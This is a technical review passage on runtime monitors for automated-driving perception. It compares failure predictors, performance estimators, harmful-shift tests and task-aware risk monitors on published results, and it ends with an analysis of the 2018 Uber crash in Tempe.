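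The monitor's input is the detector's activations. The backbone that Keser and Knoll use has four main layers. Earlier layers respond to fine detail, which helps with small or half-hidden objects, and later layers respond to the larger structure of the scene. *Run-Time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, 2024) had already found that earlier layers improve error detection for lidar, but using them takes more computation. Each layer produces a stack of maps, each showing where in the image some feature occurs. The monitor averages each map into one number, which leaves lists of 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 numbers for the four layers. Averaging keeps the lists short but discards position, and the monitor gives one verdict for the whole frame, so an alarm doesn't give the planner the error's location.

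A learned transformation converts the four lists to the same length. The monitor then has to combine them, and it does this by attention, a way of computing how much each item in a set should count. It compares a query vector $q$ with a key vector $k_\ell$ that it computes from layer $\ell$, and gives the layer the weight

$$\alpha_\ell = \frac{\exp\left(q \cdot k_\ell / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(q \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}$$

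where $d_h$ is the length of the vectors. The sum runs over the four layers and one extra learned vector that collects the result. The closer the match between query and key, the larger the weight, and all the weights add up to 1. A small network turns the blended result into a score for "error" and a score for "no error".

The scarcer error frames are in the training data, the more each one counts. With 900 correct frames and 100 error frames, each error frame counts as much as nine correct ones. This keeps the monitor from scoring well by never raising an alarm, but it also means that an output of 0.5 corresponds to a 10% chance of error in this example, not 50%. Since 10% is the average over all frames, a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would raise an alarm on any frame with above-average risk.

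At runtime, the monitor needs only activations that the detector has already computed, and it adds less than a millisecond per frame. A new version of the detector needs a new monitor but no new annotations, as long as engineers don't train the detector on the held-out frames. They can run the new detector on those frames, and the matching procedure produces new labels automatically.

### Results on KITTI and BDD100K

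Keser and Knoll tested the method on KITTI and BDD100K (BDD) with two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the newer DETR. The table compares the method with a monitor that uses only the last layer.

| Dataset and detector | AUROC, four layers | Error frames missed | AUROC, last layer only | Error frames missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.912 | 21.0% | 0.891 | 6.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.842 | 19.9% | 0.793 | 19.9% |
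| BDD100K, DETR | 0.805 | 13.2% | 0.774 | 33.3% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.716 | 3.1% | 0.697 | 4.2% |

Layer Feature Attention had the highest AUROC in all four settings, including against two other competing methods. The second layer got half the attention weight on KITTI, while the third layer got two thirds on BDD100K. Attention accounts for only part of the improvement. When Keser and Knoll weighted the four layers equally, the AUROC on KITTI with Faster R-CNN was 0.820, about halfway between the last-layer monitor and the full method. But the share of missed errors rose from 20% to 28%.

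In the first row of the table, the method with the better AUROC misses more errors than the last-layer monitor, 210 out of every 1,000 error frames compared with 60. This is possible because the miss rate depends on the chosen threshold and AUROC doesn't. Keser and Knoll don't compare the monitors at equal false-alarm rates, so an engineer can't tell from these numbers which one to install.

They don't report false-alarm rates at all, but a little arithmetic gives a lower limit. Any failure that the monitor flags has a higher score than any success that it lets pass. AUROC is the share of failure-success pairs in the right order, so it can't be lower than

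$$\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})$$

For BDD100K with Faster R-CNN, the monitor's miss rate of 3.1% is the lowest in the table. But with a recall of 0.969 and an AUROC of 0.716, it must also raise false alarms on at least 26% of the frames that the detector got right. At ten frames per second, that is two or three false alarms every second.

Keser and Knoll attribute the awkward row to DETR's accuracy on KITTI, which they say leaves few error frames to learn from, but the same arithmetic casts doubt on this explanation. They report an F1 score (the harmonic mean of recall and precision) of 0.952 for the last-layer monitor, which implies a precision of about 96% if the score refers to error frames. The monitor's AUROC of 0.891 implies a false-alarm rate of at least 5%. Precision can be that high with that many false alarms only if error frames make up at least about 60%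 of the test set. If so, errors were common, and the more likely reason for the awkward row is that almost any frame with enough objects contains a miss.

### Whether one missed object should condemn a frame

The obvious objection to this label is that crowded frames almost automatically count as errors, often because of an object that hardly matters. Suppose a detector has an independent 2% chance of missing each object. A frame with 5 objects then has a 10% chance of being an error frame, and a frame with 50 objects has a 64% chance. A monitor could therefore achieve a respectable AUROC by recognising crowded frames.

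There is some evidence against the suspicion, but it comes from the mAP label. Yatbaz and colleagues tested a monitor that used simple statistics of the image and the detector's output, including the number of boxes. Its AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.67, well below that of the monitors that used activations. The same may not hold for the any-miss label, which depends much more directly on the number of objects. A baseline that only counts detected objects would settle the question with little effort, but Keser and Knoll didn't include one in their comparison.

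A defender of failure prediction can concede most of this, because engineers can change what the label counts as a failure. They could count only misses within braking distance, or only missed people. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, train a monitor on missed safety-critical objects alone. In their survey, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman suggest sorting errors into several levels or types, since some need no safety response. But a narrower label leaves fewer failures to learn from. Keser and Knoll set aside a fifth of KITTI's 7,481 labelled images, about 1,500 frames, for training the monitor. If only 1% of those contained a dangerous miss, the monitor would have about 15 examples, so counting any miss as a failure is partly a way to get enough data.

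The label's other weakness is that its accuracy depends on the annotations. Keser and Knoll show two KITTI frames labeled "no error" on which their monitor raised an alarm. The detector had found distant vehicles in one frame and a bicycle in the other that the annotators had left out. They suggest that the alarms may reveal gaps in the annotations. That seems generous, because the detector found those objects. Adding the missing boxes would leave both frames without a miss, so the alarms would still be false by the paper's own criterion.

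Missing annotations do real harm when the detector overlooks the same objects. A frame containing such an object is labelled "no error" in the training data, so the monitor learns not to raise an alert for it. These objects are likely to be small, dark or distant, which is where a monitor is most needed. Yatbaz and colleagues also found unannotated distant objects in KITTI and thought they might confuse a monitor. Neither team reports how common the problem is.

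Engineers can reduce labeling errors by having annotators recheck a sample of frames, or by taking labels from another sensor, as Daftry and colleagues did in the forest. Switching to a shift detector doesn't avoid the problem, because the case for shift detection rests on the error rate that a developer measured in familiar conditions, using the same kind of annotations. That error rate doesn't count a pedestrian whom both the annotators and the perception system overlooked.

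## The case for estimating performance over stretches of driving

Keser and Knoll's monitor must have raised more false alarms on BDD100K than any car could slow down for. One solution is to estimate perception performance over a stretch of driving, from a second to an entire trip, instead of judging single frames. A performance monitor of this kind raises an alarm only when its estimate for the whole stretch falls below an agreed level. Fog that doesn't harm perception shouldn't trigger an alarm, and neither should an isolated error.

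Averaging also gets more out of a weak monitor. Take the hypothetical failure predictor from the previous section, which flags 80% of errors and 10% of correct frames. When perception fails on 3.3% of frames, the predictor flags 12.3% of all frames, and most of those alarms are false. If the error rate rises to 15%, it flags 20.5%. Over a minute at 10 frames per second, that means 123 flagged frames instead of 74, a difference that chance would almost never produce if the frames were independent. (They aren't, so a real monitor would need longer.)

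An engineer can also work backwards from the flagged share $m$ to the error rate $e$, given the predictor's recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $a$:

$$e = \frac{m - a}{r - a}$$

The formula holds only while $r$ and $a$ keep their values from testing. If fog doubles the false-alarm rate to 20% but leaves perception's error rate at 3.3%, the predictor flags 22% of frames and the formula gives an error rate of 17%. All performance monitors that work without labels depend on a similar condition.

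### Predicting mean average precision

One group of monitors predicts an object detector's mean average precision (mAP). To compute average precision for pedestrians, an engineer ranks the detector's pedestrian boxes by confidence and, after each box, calculates the precision and recall so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Suppose there are four pedestrians and the detector reports four boxes, of which only the third-ranked is wrong. Each correct box adds 0.25 to the recall, at precisions of 1, 1 and 0.75, so the average precision is 0.69. If the average precision for vehicles, the only other class, is 0.91, the mAP is the mean of the two, 0.80.

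Rahman's single-frame monitor treated a chosen percentage of frames, those with the lowest mAP, as failures. Its AUROC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90 when the test frames came from the same dataset as the training frames, and from 0.59 to 0.86 when they came from a different dataset.

As a baseline, Rahman counted the detector's confident boxes, assuming that crowded frames would be harder. On KITTI, with one version of the detector, the count had an AUROC of 0.11, far worse than chance. But reversing the ranking, so that frames with fewer boxes are rated more likely to fail, gives 0.89, which beats the trained monitor's 0.85. On BDD the reversed count reaches only 0.64, well below the trained monitor. At least on KITTI, then, a monitor could score well by responding to little more than the number of objects.

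In *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) estimated mAP over a sliding window of ten frames instead of a single frame. A tiny change of viewpoint can alter a detector's output, so mAP may jump between neighbouring frames although nothing important has changed, and a monitor that follows every jump raises needless alarms. The score changes more smoothly when it is calculated over ten frames.

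For each frame, this monitor averages the activation maps in each backbone layer into a single map, which preserves the positions of strong responses. It stacks these maps across the ten frames, and a second network assigns the window to one of five bands of mAP, each 0.2 wide. The two lowest bands, below 0.4, trigger an alarm. The monitor adds about 3 milliseconds to the detector's 28.

In a demanding test, Rahman and colleagues trained the detector on one driving dataset and the monitor on a second, then tested both on a third. The monitor's AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.93, and at a false-alarm rate of 5% it flagged 88% to 95% of the low-scoring windows. These results are much better than the single-frame monitor's across datasets, but the network design and the definition of failure also changed, so the improvement can't all be attributed to using windows.

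Some of the figures contradict each other. In one setting, the monitor reportedly catches 95.3% of low-scoring windows at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but needs a rate of 10.9% to catch 95%. The results are therefore best treated as approximate.

### Estimating lane detection

*LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) estimates a lane detector's F1 score over segments of about 200 consecutive frames, or 20 seconds at 10 frames per second. A detector trained in clear weather scored 0.61 in clear weather, 0.63 in fog and 0.47 in rain. Another, trained by day, scored 0.63 by day and 0.61 at night. A perfect shift detector would raise an alarm in fog and at night, even though lane detection was about as good as usual, while a perfect performance monitor would raise one only in rain.

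LanePerf combines general image features from the CLIP network with the detector's features for each lane it found. If the detector finds no lanes, a learned placeholder replaces the lane features, since an empty result may be a failure or correct, for instance while the car is turning. A small network then predicts the F1 score.

Its estimates were off by 0.117 on average, a modest improvement on the 0.130 error from simply averaging the detector's own confidence scores. An error of 0.117 is also nearly as large as the drop in performance from clear weather to rain, so one segment is often too little to tell the two apart. Estimates from the image description alone were the worst of the versions tested, which suggests that you can't tell how well a particular detector handles a scene just from what the scene looks like. Wu and colleagues want such estimates mainly for testing before release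 and for the unlabelled recordings that car fleets collect every day.

### Accuracy without labels

Performance monitors of this kind need labelled examples for training. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simpler method for image classifiers, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which needs only labelled familiar images to set one number.

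Suppose a classifier gets 80 of 1,000 familiar images wrong. The engineer sorts the images by the classifier's confidence and places a threshold $t$ so that exactly 80 of them fall below it, say at 0.7. On 1,000 new images without labels, 210 have a confidence below 0.7, so the estimated error rate is 21%. In symbols, with $s(x)$ for the confidence, the threshold satisfies

$$P_{\text{source}}\big(s(x) < t\big) = P_{\text{source}}(\text{wrong})$$

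and the estimate for the new data is $P_{\text{new}}(s(x) < t)$.

The 80 images below the threshold needn't be the 80 that the classifier got wrong. Perhaps only 50 of them are, and the other 30 errors have high confidence. The count still comes out right because 30 correct images with low confidence make up for them. In general, the error of the estimate is

$$P_{\text{new}}(s(x) < t,\ \text{right}) - P_{\text{new}}(s(x) \ge t,\ \text{wrong})$$

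The two terms cancel on the familiar images because the engineer chose $t$ so that they would. ATC works on new data as long as the terms still cancel, and it underestimates the error rate if the classifier becomes confidently wrong more often.

On new collections of ImageNet-style photographs, ATC's estimates of accuracy were off by as little as 0.8 percentage points on average. They were off by 7 to 18 points when the new images showed unfamiliar varieties of known classes, which is the closest counterpart to an overturned truck. ATC still did better than the other methods on these images.

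Wu and colleagues adapted ATC to their lane detector and found an average error of 0.183, against 0.130 for plain average confidence. They think fitting the threshold to familiar data made ATC's estimates less reliable on other data. Neither method accounts for missed objects, because a missed lane or pedestrian has no confidence score and can't lower the estimate.

Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data under every kind of shift. To see why, suppose a classifier identifies upright shapes at the roadside as pedestrians if they look wide and as posts otherwise. In the labelled data, half the shapes are pedestrians. 90% of the pedestrians and 30% of the posts look wide, so the classifier is wrong 20% of the time.

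In a new town, the share of wide shapes rises from 60% to 84%. If the only change is that pedestrians now make up 90% of the shapes, the error rate falls to 12%. If instead wide shapes have become more common, but a quarter of them are still posts and an eighth of the narrow ones are still pedestrians, the error rate rises to 23%. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases, so any method that estimates the error rate from them will be wrong in at least one.

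An engineer who knows how the data have shifted can choose a suitable method for estimating perception's accuracy, but the monitor can't determine the kind of shift from the images alone. Advocates of shift detection therefore have a good argument that an accuracy estimate rests on an assumption about the shift in conditions where nobody has checked perception against labels.

### Testing whether a shift does harm

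If some labels are available, a monitor can test for a rise in the error rate directly. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a warning should follow only a rise that matters. Their test compares two bounds:

$$\text{alarm when } L_t > U + \varepsilon$$

$U$ is an upper bound on the error rate in familiar conditions, $L_t$ is a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began, and $\varepsilon$ is the increase the engineer will tolerate. If perception fails on 5% of 1,000 familiar frames and the statistical margin is 2.5 percentage points, $U$ is 7.5%. With a tolerance of 5 points, the alarm goes off once $L_t$ exceeds 12.5%.

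Checking an ordinary statistical bound after every new label would eventually produce a false alarm, because each check adds another chance of one. Podkopaev and Ramdas avoid this by using bounds that hold simultaneously at all times. If no harmful shift occurs, the probability of ever raising an alarm stays below a limit $\delta$ that the engineer sets. The method allows any form of shift and an error rate that drifts.

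The test was tried on small photographs with three levels of simulated fog. The model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and an error meant the true label was missing from the set. Only the thickest fog was consistently harmful. With handwritten digits, the consistently harmful change was moving the digit within the image, though a person would still read it easily.

The method is awkward to use in a car because somebody has to supply labels, perhaps by annotating a sample of frames after each day's driving. The guarantee also assumes independent observations, but neighbouring video frames are not independent, so the sample has to be spread out.

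An average taken since the start of monitoring also responds slowly. Suppose perception fails on 5% of frames for 15 minutes, then on 50%. Even with a label for every frame, the overall average takes another three minutes to pass 12.5%. Starting a fresh test at every frame avoids this delay, but the theory guarantees only an average of $1/\delta$ frames between false alarms. With $\delta$ at 1%, that is 100 frames, or ten seconds at ten frames per second.

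Later work has concentrated on detection delay. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a scheme whose expected delay is shorter for larger rises in error. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims for both fast detection and control of false alarms.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a failure predictor. The researchers use labelled familiar data to find a threshold at which at most a fifth of the predictor's flags are false, then track the share of new observations it flags. They subtract the share of false flags measured on the familiar data, then compare the result with the familiar level. The predictor can estimate error sizes poorly as long as it mostly ranks large errors above small ones.

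The guarantee against false alarms now assumes that the share of observations the predictor wrongly flags does not rise in operation. Fog could easily violate this assumption by making the predictor flag frames that perception handles correctly, and the test would then report a harmless shift as harmful. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their experiments, but these mostly used tabular data such as house prices and census records. On the census data, the test detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false.

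### Monitoring inputs and outputs together

A drop in performance doesn't show what caused it, and the remedy for a worn camera differs from the remedy for an unfamiliar place. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) run one monitor on the inputs and another on the outputs to tell such causes apart. Their main example is a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway with a network that uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline.

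Each monitor trains a small network to guess which of two samples is the more recent. If nothing has changed, the guesses are right half the time. The monitor keeps a running score

$$M_n = \frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}$$

where $e$ is the mathematical constant 2.718 and $S_n$ counts the correct guesses among the first $n$. A correct guess multiplies the score by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54. These factors average exactly 1, so without a shift the score has no tendency to grow. A process with this property is called a martingale, and the probability that this one ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The monitor raises an alarm at 100, which takes 13 correct guesses in a row.

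When Hindy and colleagues made the images grainy, the input monitor raised an alarm after about 16 samples on average and the output monitor after 26. At a new airport, the output monitor raised an alarm first, after 16 samples, and the input monitor after 23. The monitor that raised the first alarm correctly indicated the cause in every trial. Replacing the sensor after the images became grainy brought the network's mean squared error to 0.175, close to its original 0.17, while retraining left it at 0.428.

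A shift in the inputs alone can be harmful. In the experiment, the grainy images raised the error from 0.17 to 0.885, more than the new airport did. The output monitor checks whether the estimates have the same distribution as before, not whether each one is right. A network that confused left with right could produce the same spread of estimates and be wrong almost every time. The pair of monitors helps an engineer decide what to repair, but the engineer still needs labels or an estimate of the error to decide whether a shift is harmful.

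### One missed pedestrian

The main objection to performance monitors is that average performance can stay high even when the detector misses a pedestrian, who could die as a result. A ten-frame window can hide such a miss just as a single frame's mAP can. If the detector finds every vehicle in the window but never the only pedestrian, the mAP is 0.5. The ten-frame monitor's threshold is 0.4, so it would raise no alarm even if it estimated mAP perfectly. Longer windows also take time to fill, and at 50 km/h a car travels nearly 280 metres in 200 frames.

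Advocates can concede all of this and reply that a performance monitor is for slower decisions, such as reducing speed or treating the present conditions as outside the operational design domain (ODD). Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021), in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*, see it as a trigger for handing control to a person or to a less capable but safer system. They also describe a robot that was allowed to operate autonomously in a place only if earlier visits suggested that its pedestrian detector would work well there. Hindy and colleagues similarly think that a sudden dangerous anomaly calls for an immediate fallback, while a change in the distribution can inform decisions about later trips.

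Slowing down helps when perception is making more mistakes. A car approaching a pedestrian from 30 metres away processes about 22 frames on the way at 50 km/h and 36 at 30 km/h, so the detector has more chances to find the person at the lower speed. The braking distance also falls by almost two thirds. But a pedestrian whom the detector misses in every frame still needs other protection, such as a second sensor or a monitor that judges single frames.

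Engineers could make the average more relevant by counting only dangerous misses, but these are rare, so estimating their rate takes a long time. If perception makes one dangerous miss in 10,000 frames, a car processing 10 frames per second would average ten in almost three hours of driving. If the rate doubled, it would average twenty. By the time the monitor had enough data to detect the increase, the weather that caused it might have passed.

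## The case for flagging only errors that affect the vehicle's behaviour

Suppose a lorry is standing at the side of the road, and the perception system draws its box 2 metres wide instead of 2.5, cutting off the side nearest the traffic. The intersection over union is 0.8, so the detection would meet even the strict runway criterion. But if the planner leaves a gap of only 40 centimetres from the box, the car will hit the lorry. The system may also miss a van parked behind a fence. If any missed object counts as a failure, that frame is labelled a failure even though no route the car could take goes near the van.

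Supporters of task-aware monitoring conclude that monitors should target errors that affect the vehicle's behaviour, rather than novelty or perception error in general. TRIM does this crudely, by counting only missed objects on the road ahead. More ambitious monitors calculate how an error affects the vehicle's plan.

### Weighing a wrong forecast by its cost

In most driving software, a prediction module between perception and planning forecasts where other road users will go. These forecasts are often wrong because people are hard to predict. In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) wanted an alarm only for harmful mistakes. For example, if the module expects a neighbouring car to go straight, the mistake is harmless when the car turns away but may cause a crash when it turns into the vehicle's lane.

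Their monitor tells the two apart using the planner's cost, the number used to rank possible paths. A path has a higher cost if it comes close to other road users, breaks the speed limit or strays from the route. The prediction module supplies $M$ possible futures, and the planner computes the cost of its plan in each. When the predicted moment arrives, the monitor computes the cost of the vehicle's actual situation. It raises an alarm if at most $n$ of the $M$ predicted costs are higher than this observed cost.

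Farid and colleagues define an anomaly as an observed cost in the top share $p$ of the predicted distribution, and prove a limit on false alarms:

$$\text{false-alarm probability} \le \sum_{i=0}^{n} \binom{M}{i} p^i (1-p)^{M-i}$$

With $p$ at 5% and $n$ at 0, the sum is $0.95^M$, so sampling 59 futures keeps the false alarm rate below 5%. The limits on false alarms and missed anomalies always add up to 1, so the limit on missed anomalies is then 95%, which is too high to be useful. The monitor performed much better in practice than these limits guarantee.

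The main test used 2,568 short, hand-labelled stretches of simulated driving based on nuPlan, a public driving dataset. About 3.5% contained a harmful wrong forecast. The cost-based monitor had an AUROC of 0.946, compared with 0.693 for a monitor that reacted whenever a road user did something the prediction module had rated unlikely. On recordings of human drivers, none of which contained a collision, the unlikelihood monitor flagged 58.5% of cases and the cost-based one about 6%, so road users evidently do many unlikely things that don't matter.

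False alarms remain a problem. At its best threshold, the cost-based monitor missed 7.9% of the harmful forecasts and flagged 8.4% of the rest. On this dataset, that comes to about 83 correct alarms and 208 false ones. The monitor also can't raise an alarm until the other car has done something unexpected, so it helps only if the vehicle still has room to react.

A bad outcome doesn't prove that a better forecast would have helped, either, since every available path may have been bad. *Regret* usually means how much worse a choice turned out than the best available choice would have. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) proposes a regret metric for finding the forecasts that matter.

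### Locating a fault from disagreements

Farid and colleagues' monitor takes the list of objects from perception as given. Judging how much an error in that list matters first requires some idea of what the error is. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone worked on this problem in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022), which uses disagreements between the parts of a perception system to locate faults.

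Suppose the lidar and radar modules both report a car ahead and the camera module doesn't. A single fault in the camera module would explain this. Otherwise the lidar and radar must both be wrong in the same way, which takes two faults. The simplest version of the method records the modules and the tests that compare them in a diagnostic graph, then searches for the smallest set of faults that explains the results. Other versions calculate probabilities on the graph or train a neural network on it. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone report that the method beat the baselines with negligible extra computing when they tested it in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's driving software.

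None of this requires judging whether the scene is familiar, but it does require that the modules fail separately. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) points out that several modules can be wrong and still agree. If the lidar and radar both reported the same nonexistent car, the explanation with the fewest faults would be that the camera was wrong. If all three missed a pedestrian, every test would pass.

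### Comparing two versions of the scene

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) uses the located fault to build a second version of the scene. If the camera module missed an obstacle and the system discarded the radar's detection of it, the second version includes the obstacle. The prediction module then samples 1,000 futures from each version, and the monitor computes how dangerous the current plan is in each future.

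Let $A$ be the danger cost in the scene as perceived and $B$ the cost in the plausible alternative. The relative scenario risk is

$$\Pr(B > \theta \mid A \le \theta)$$

This is the probability that the plan is dangerous in the alternative scene given that it looks acceptable in the perceived one. The threshold $\theta$ adapts to the traffic because it is a percentile of the costs in the perceived scene. At the 95% level, 95% of the futures in that scene have a cost of at most $\theta$. When a car cuts in sharply, costs rise in both scenes and $\theta$ rises too, so the car doesn't trigger an alarm about an unrelated error, such as a slightly wrong speed for a distant cyclist.

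The monitor raises an alarm when a lower bound on this risk exceeds 0.9. If the alternative scene exceeds $\theta$ in 97% of futures, the bound is $1 - 0.03/0.95 = 0.97$, ignoring sampling error, and the monitor raises an alarm. If it exceeds $\theta$ in half of them, the bound is 0.47 and there is no alarm. A threshold of 0.9 seems high when one of the possibilities is an undetected pedestrian, though engineers can lower it.

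Antonante and colleagues designed 100 simulated scenarios with perception faults, 24 of which ended in a collision. With $\theta$ at the 99% level, the monitor warned of 22 collisions and raised false alarms in 5 of the other 76 scenarios. The first warning came an average of 4.7 seconds before the collision. A baseline that assumed every road user might try to collide with the car caught 23 of the 24 collisions, but only 24% of its alarms were right, the same as if it had raised an alarm in every scenario.

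The statistical guarantee doesn't cover that best setting. With 1,000 samples, the theorem requires a margin of about 3.9 percentage points, and 99% plus 3.9 is more than 100%, so the lower bound is zero. An informative bound would require about 15,000 samples. The guarantee does apply at the 95% level, where the monitor caught 23 of the 24 with a precision of 68%.

A more serious limitation is that the experiment gave the monitor most of the information it would have to infer on the road. Antonante and colleagues assumed that something else had already found the fault, and they made the alternative scenes by adding a little noise to the true ones, about 20 centimetres in position. The results are good evidence that the risk calculation works when it is already known roughly what perception missed. They left the harder problem of finding that out on the road for later work.

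### Keeping a way out

Whether an error is dangerous also depends on how much error the controller can tolerate. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) fix that amount in advance and make sure that the vehicle always has somewhere safe to go if the perception error exceeds it. Their controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short distance ahead, takes the first step and plans again. Their main example is a simulated aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, much like the one Hindy and colleagues used.

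1. Engineers state the largest perception error that the controller must tolerate. For the aircraft, this is 7 degrees in heading and 1.3 metres sideways.

2. They choose a recovery set, a set of states in which the vehicle stays safe without the perception network. The aircraft can stand still. A delivery drone can sit on the ground, as long as it isn't on a busy road.

3. At every step, the controller makes two plans, one towards the goal and one into the recovery set. The fallback plan may use only measurements that survive a perception failure, such as the aircraft's speed, and it has to work for any error within the bound. Both plans start with the same action, so the vehicle can take that action and still have a fallback.

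4. A shift detector scores each image. The aircraft's detector uses the reconstruction error of a network trained on clear morning images.

5. If the score passes a threshold, the vehicle follows the fallback plan that it made one step earlier, when perception was still within the bound.

In a simulation, the third step made the drone slow down before a road until it had a plan for landing on the far side. A version that looked for a fallback only after its vision failed came down on the road.

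To set the threshold, engineers record trial runs and note the novelty score at the moment when perception error first exceeds the bound. If 99 runs contain such a moment and the risk setting is 5%, the monitor raises an alarm on any score above the fifth-lowest of the 99. The probability of missing the moment in a new run is then at most 6%, which is the 5% risk setting plus 1% to account for the limited number of examples. This limit holds even if the novelty score tracks perception error poorly, because a poor score only lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms.

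The detector in this scheme still computes novelty, but calibration has made it a failure predictor, so an alarm now means that the perception error has probably exceeded a stated threshold. Engineers need some examples of failure to calibrate it, but not many. Sinha and colleagues trained the perception network on 40,000 images and calibrated the monitor with 100 runs in mixed weather. In 900 further runs, the miss rate stayed within the limit, and at a 5% risk setting there were almost no false alarms.

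In a test with a 10% risk setting, the aircraft never left the runway. More than 80% of the runs that the monitor stopped would otherwise have ended in failure. The rest would have been fine, so even this monitor reacts to some errors that don't matter.

For the guarantee to hold on a road, the trial runs must come from the same mix of conditions as later driving. Otherwise, the miss rate can rise by an amount that nobody can calculate beforehand. The vehicle also needs a recovery set. An aircraft alone on a runway can stop, but a car on a motorway would have to reach the hard shoulder, and without working perception it may hit somebody standing there. Sinha and colleagues tested aircraft and drones, not cars.

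### Predicting collisions in end-to-end planners

Many recent systems use one large network to turn sensor data into a planned path. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built RiskMonitor for these systems. It predicts whether the planned path will lead to a collision, rather than whether perception is correct.

Training usually includes a collision loss, which penalises such planners when a planned path comes too close to another road user. Xiong and colleagues freeze a trained planner, run it on recorded drives, and label each plan by whether it comes within a metre of where another road user actually went. About 8% of plans did. A small network learns to predict this label from the planner's tokens, the lists of numbers it computes for its own path and for each road user. The better of two versions also receives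 the predicted positions of the other road users relative to the path.

On nuScenes, this version had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91 for all four planners tested. With the threshold set to catch half of the collisions, 47% to 63% of its alarms were correct. With the threshold set to catch 70%, only 37% to 43% were correct. These "collisions" include near passes, and the recorded road users can't react to the plan.

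Xiong and colleagues also tried a simple rule that checks whether the planned path overlaps the planner's own forecasts. For two of the planners, the rule was more precise than RiskMonitor when catching half of the collisions. But when catching 70% of them, its precision was only 11% to 19%, because it gives a score of zero to every plan that looks clear in the planner's forecast. RiskMonitor learned from actual outcomes, so it can detect signs of danger that the forecast leaves out.

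They then let the monitor brake a simulated car. In scenarios built to be dangerous, one planner's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. This is rare and valuable evidence that a monitor's alarms can prevent crashes. However, about half the test cases in those scenarios were dangerous, so the result is a poor guide to how often the car would brake unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. *Argus* (2025) describes another runtime framework for end-to-end systems, meant to mitigate hazards as they arise and improve the driving.

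### The crash in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash is a good test of these ideas because investigators published what the car's software computed in the last seconds before impact. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was travelling at about 72 km/h at night on a dry, lit street in Tempe, Arizona. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk.

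| Seconds before impact | The software's classification | Its predicted path for her |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the way |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then along the next lane |
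| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was crossing. When it detected the emergency, it waited a second before braking, a delay Uber had added because of concern about false alarms. The NTSB named the human operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor.

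This estimate of what a monitor could have done is analysis, not an NTSB finding. Under the software's braking limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It had 74 metres left 3.9 seconds before impact, roughly 50 at 2.6 seconds and 28 at 1.5 seconds. A useful alarm therefore had to come more than two seconds before impact.

A shift detector that scored whole images might well have raised no alarm, because the car was on its second lap of a mapped test route, in conditions that Uber allowed. A detector that scored individual objects would have had a better chance of raising one, since a person walking a bicycle across a main road at night is unusual. A monitor for the operational design domain would have raised no alarm, because the speed, road and weather were all within limits.

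Keser and Knoll count a detection as a match only if its class is right, so by their label every frame in which the software classified the woman as a vehicle was a failure. It is impossible to say whether a trained failure predictor would have recognised those frames. A simple consistency check could have caught the problem more easily, because the software had changed the object's class twice by 4.2 seconds before impact, when the car was still 80 metres away. A performance monitor would probably have reacted too late, if at all, since one badly tracked object may not lower average performance much.

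A task-aware monitor's result depends on which scene it uses. If it had connected the woman's measured positions, regardless of how the software classified her, and built an alternative scene with a person walking across the road, the danger would have been clear while the car could still stop. A monitor that relied on the software's own predicted paths would have rated the misclassifications harmless until 1.5 seconds before impact, because until then every predicted path kept her out of the car's way.

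Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. Uber claimed that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). If so, this change would have helped more than most of the monitors above.

### When the scene or the planner is wrong

Tempe illustrates the main objection to task-aware monitoring, that a monitor has to estimate which errors matter and may do so from the same scene that contains the error. Farid and colleagues compute the observed cost from perception's output, so a pedestrian whom perception misses adds nothing to the cost. Antonante and colleagues avoid this problem only if at least one module perceives the object correctly. Assuming the worst about everything unseen removes the dependence on perception's output, but then the monitor raises alarms almost constantly, as Antonante and colleagues'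 collision-seeking baseline does.

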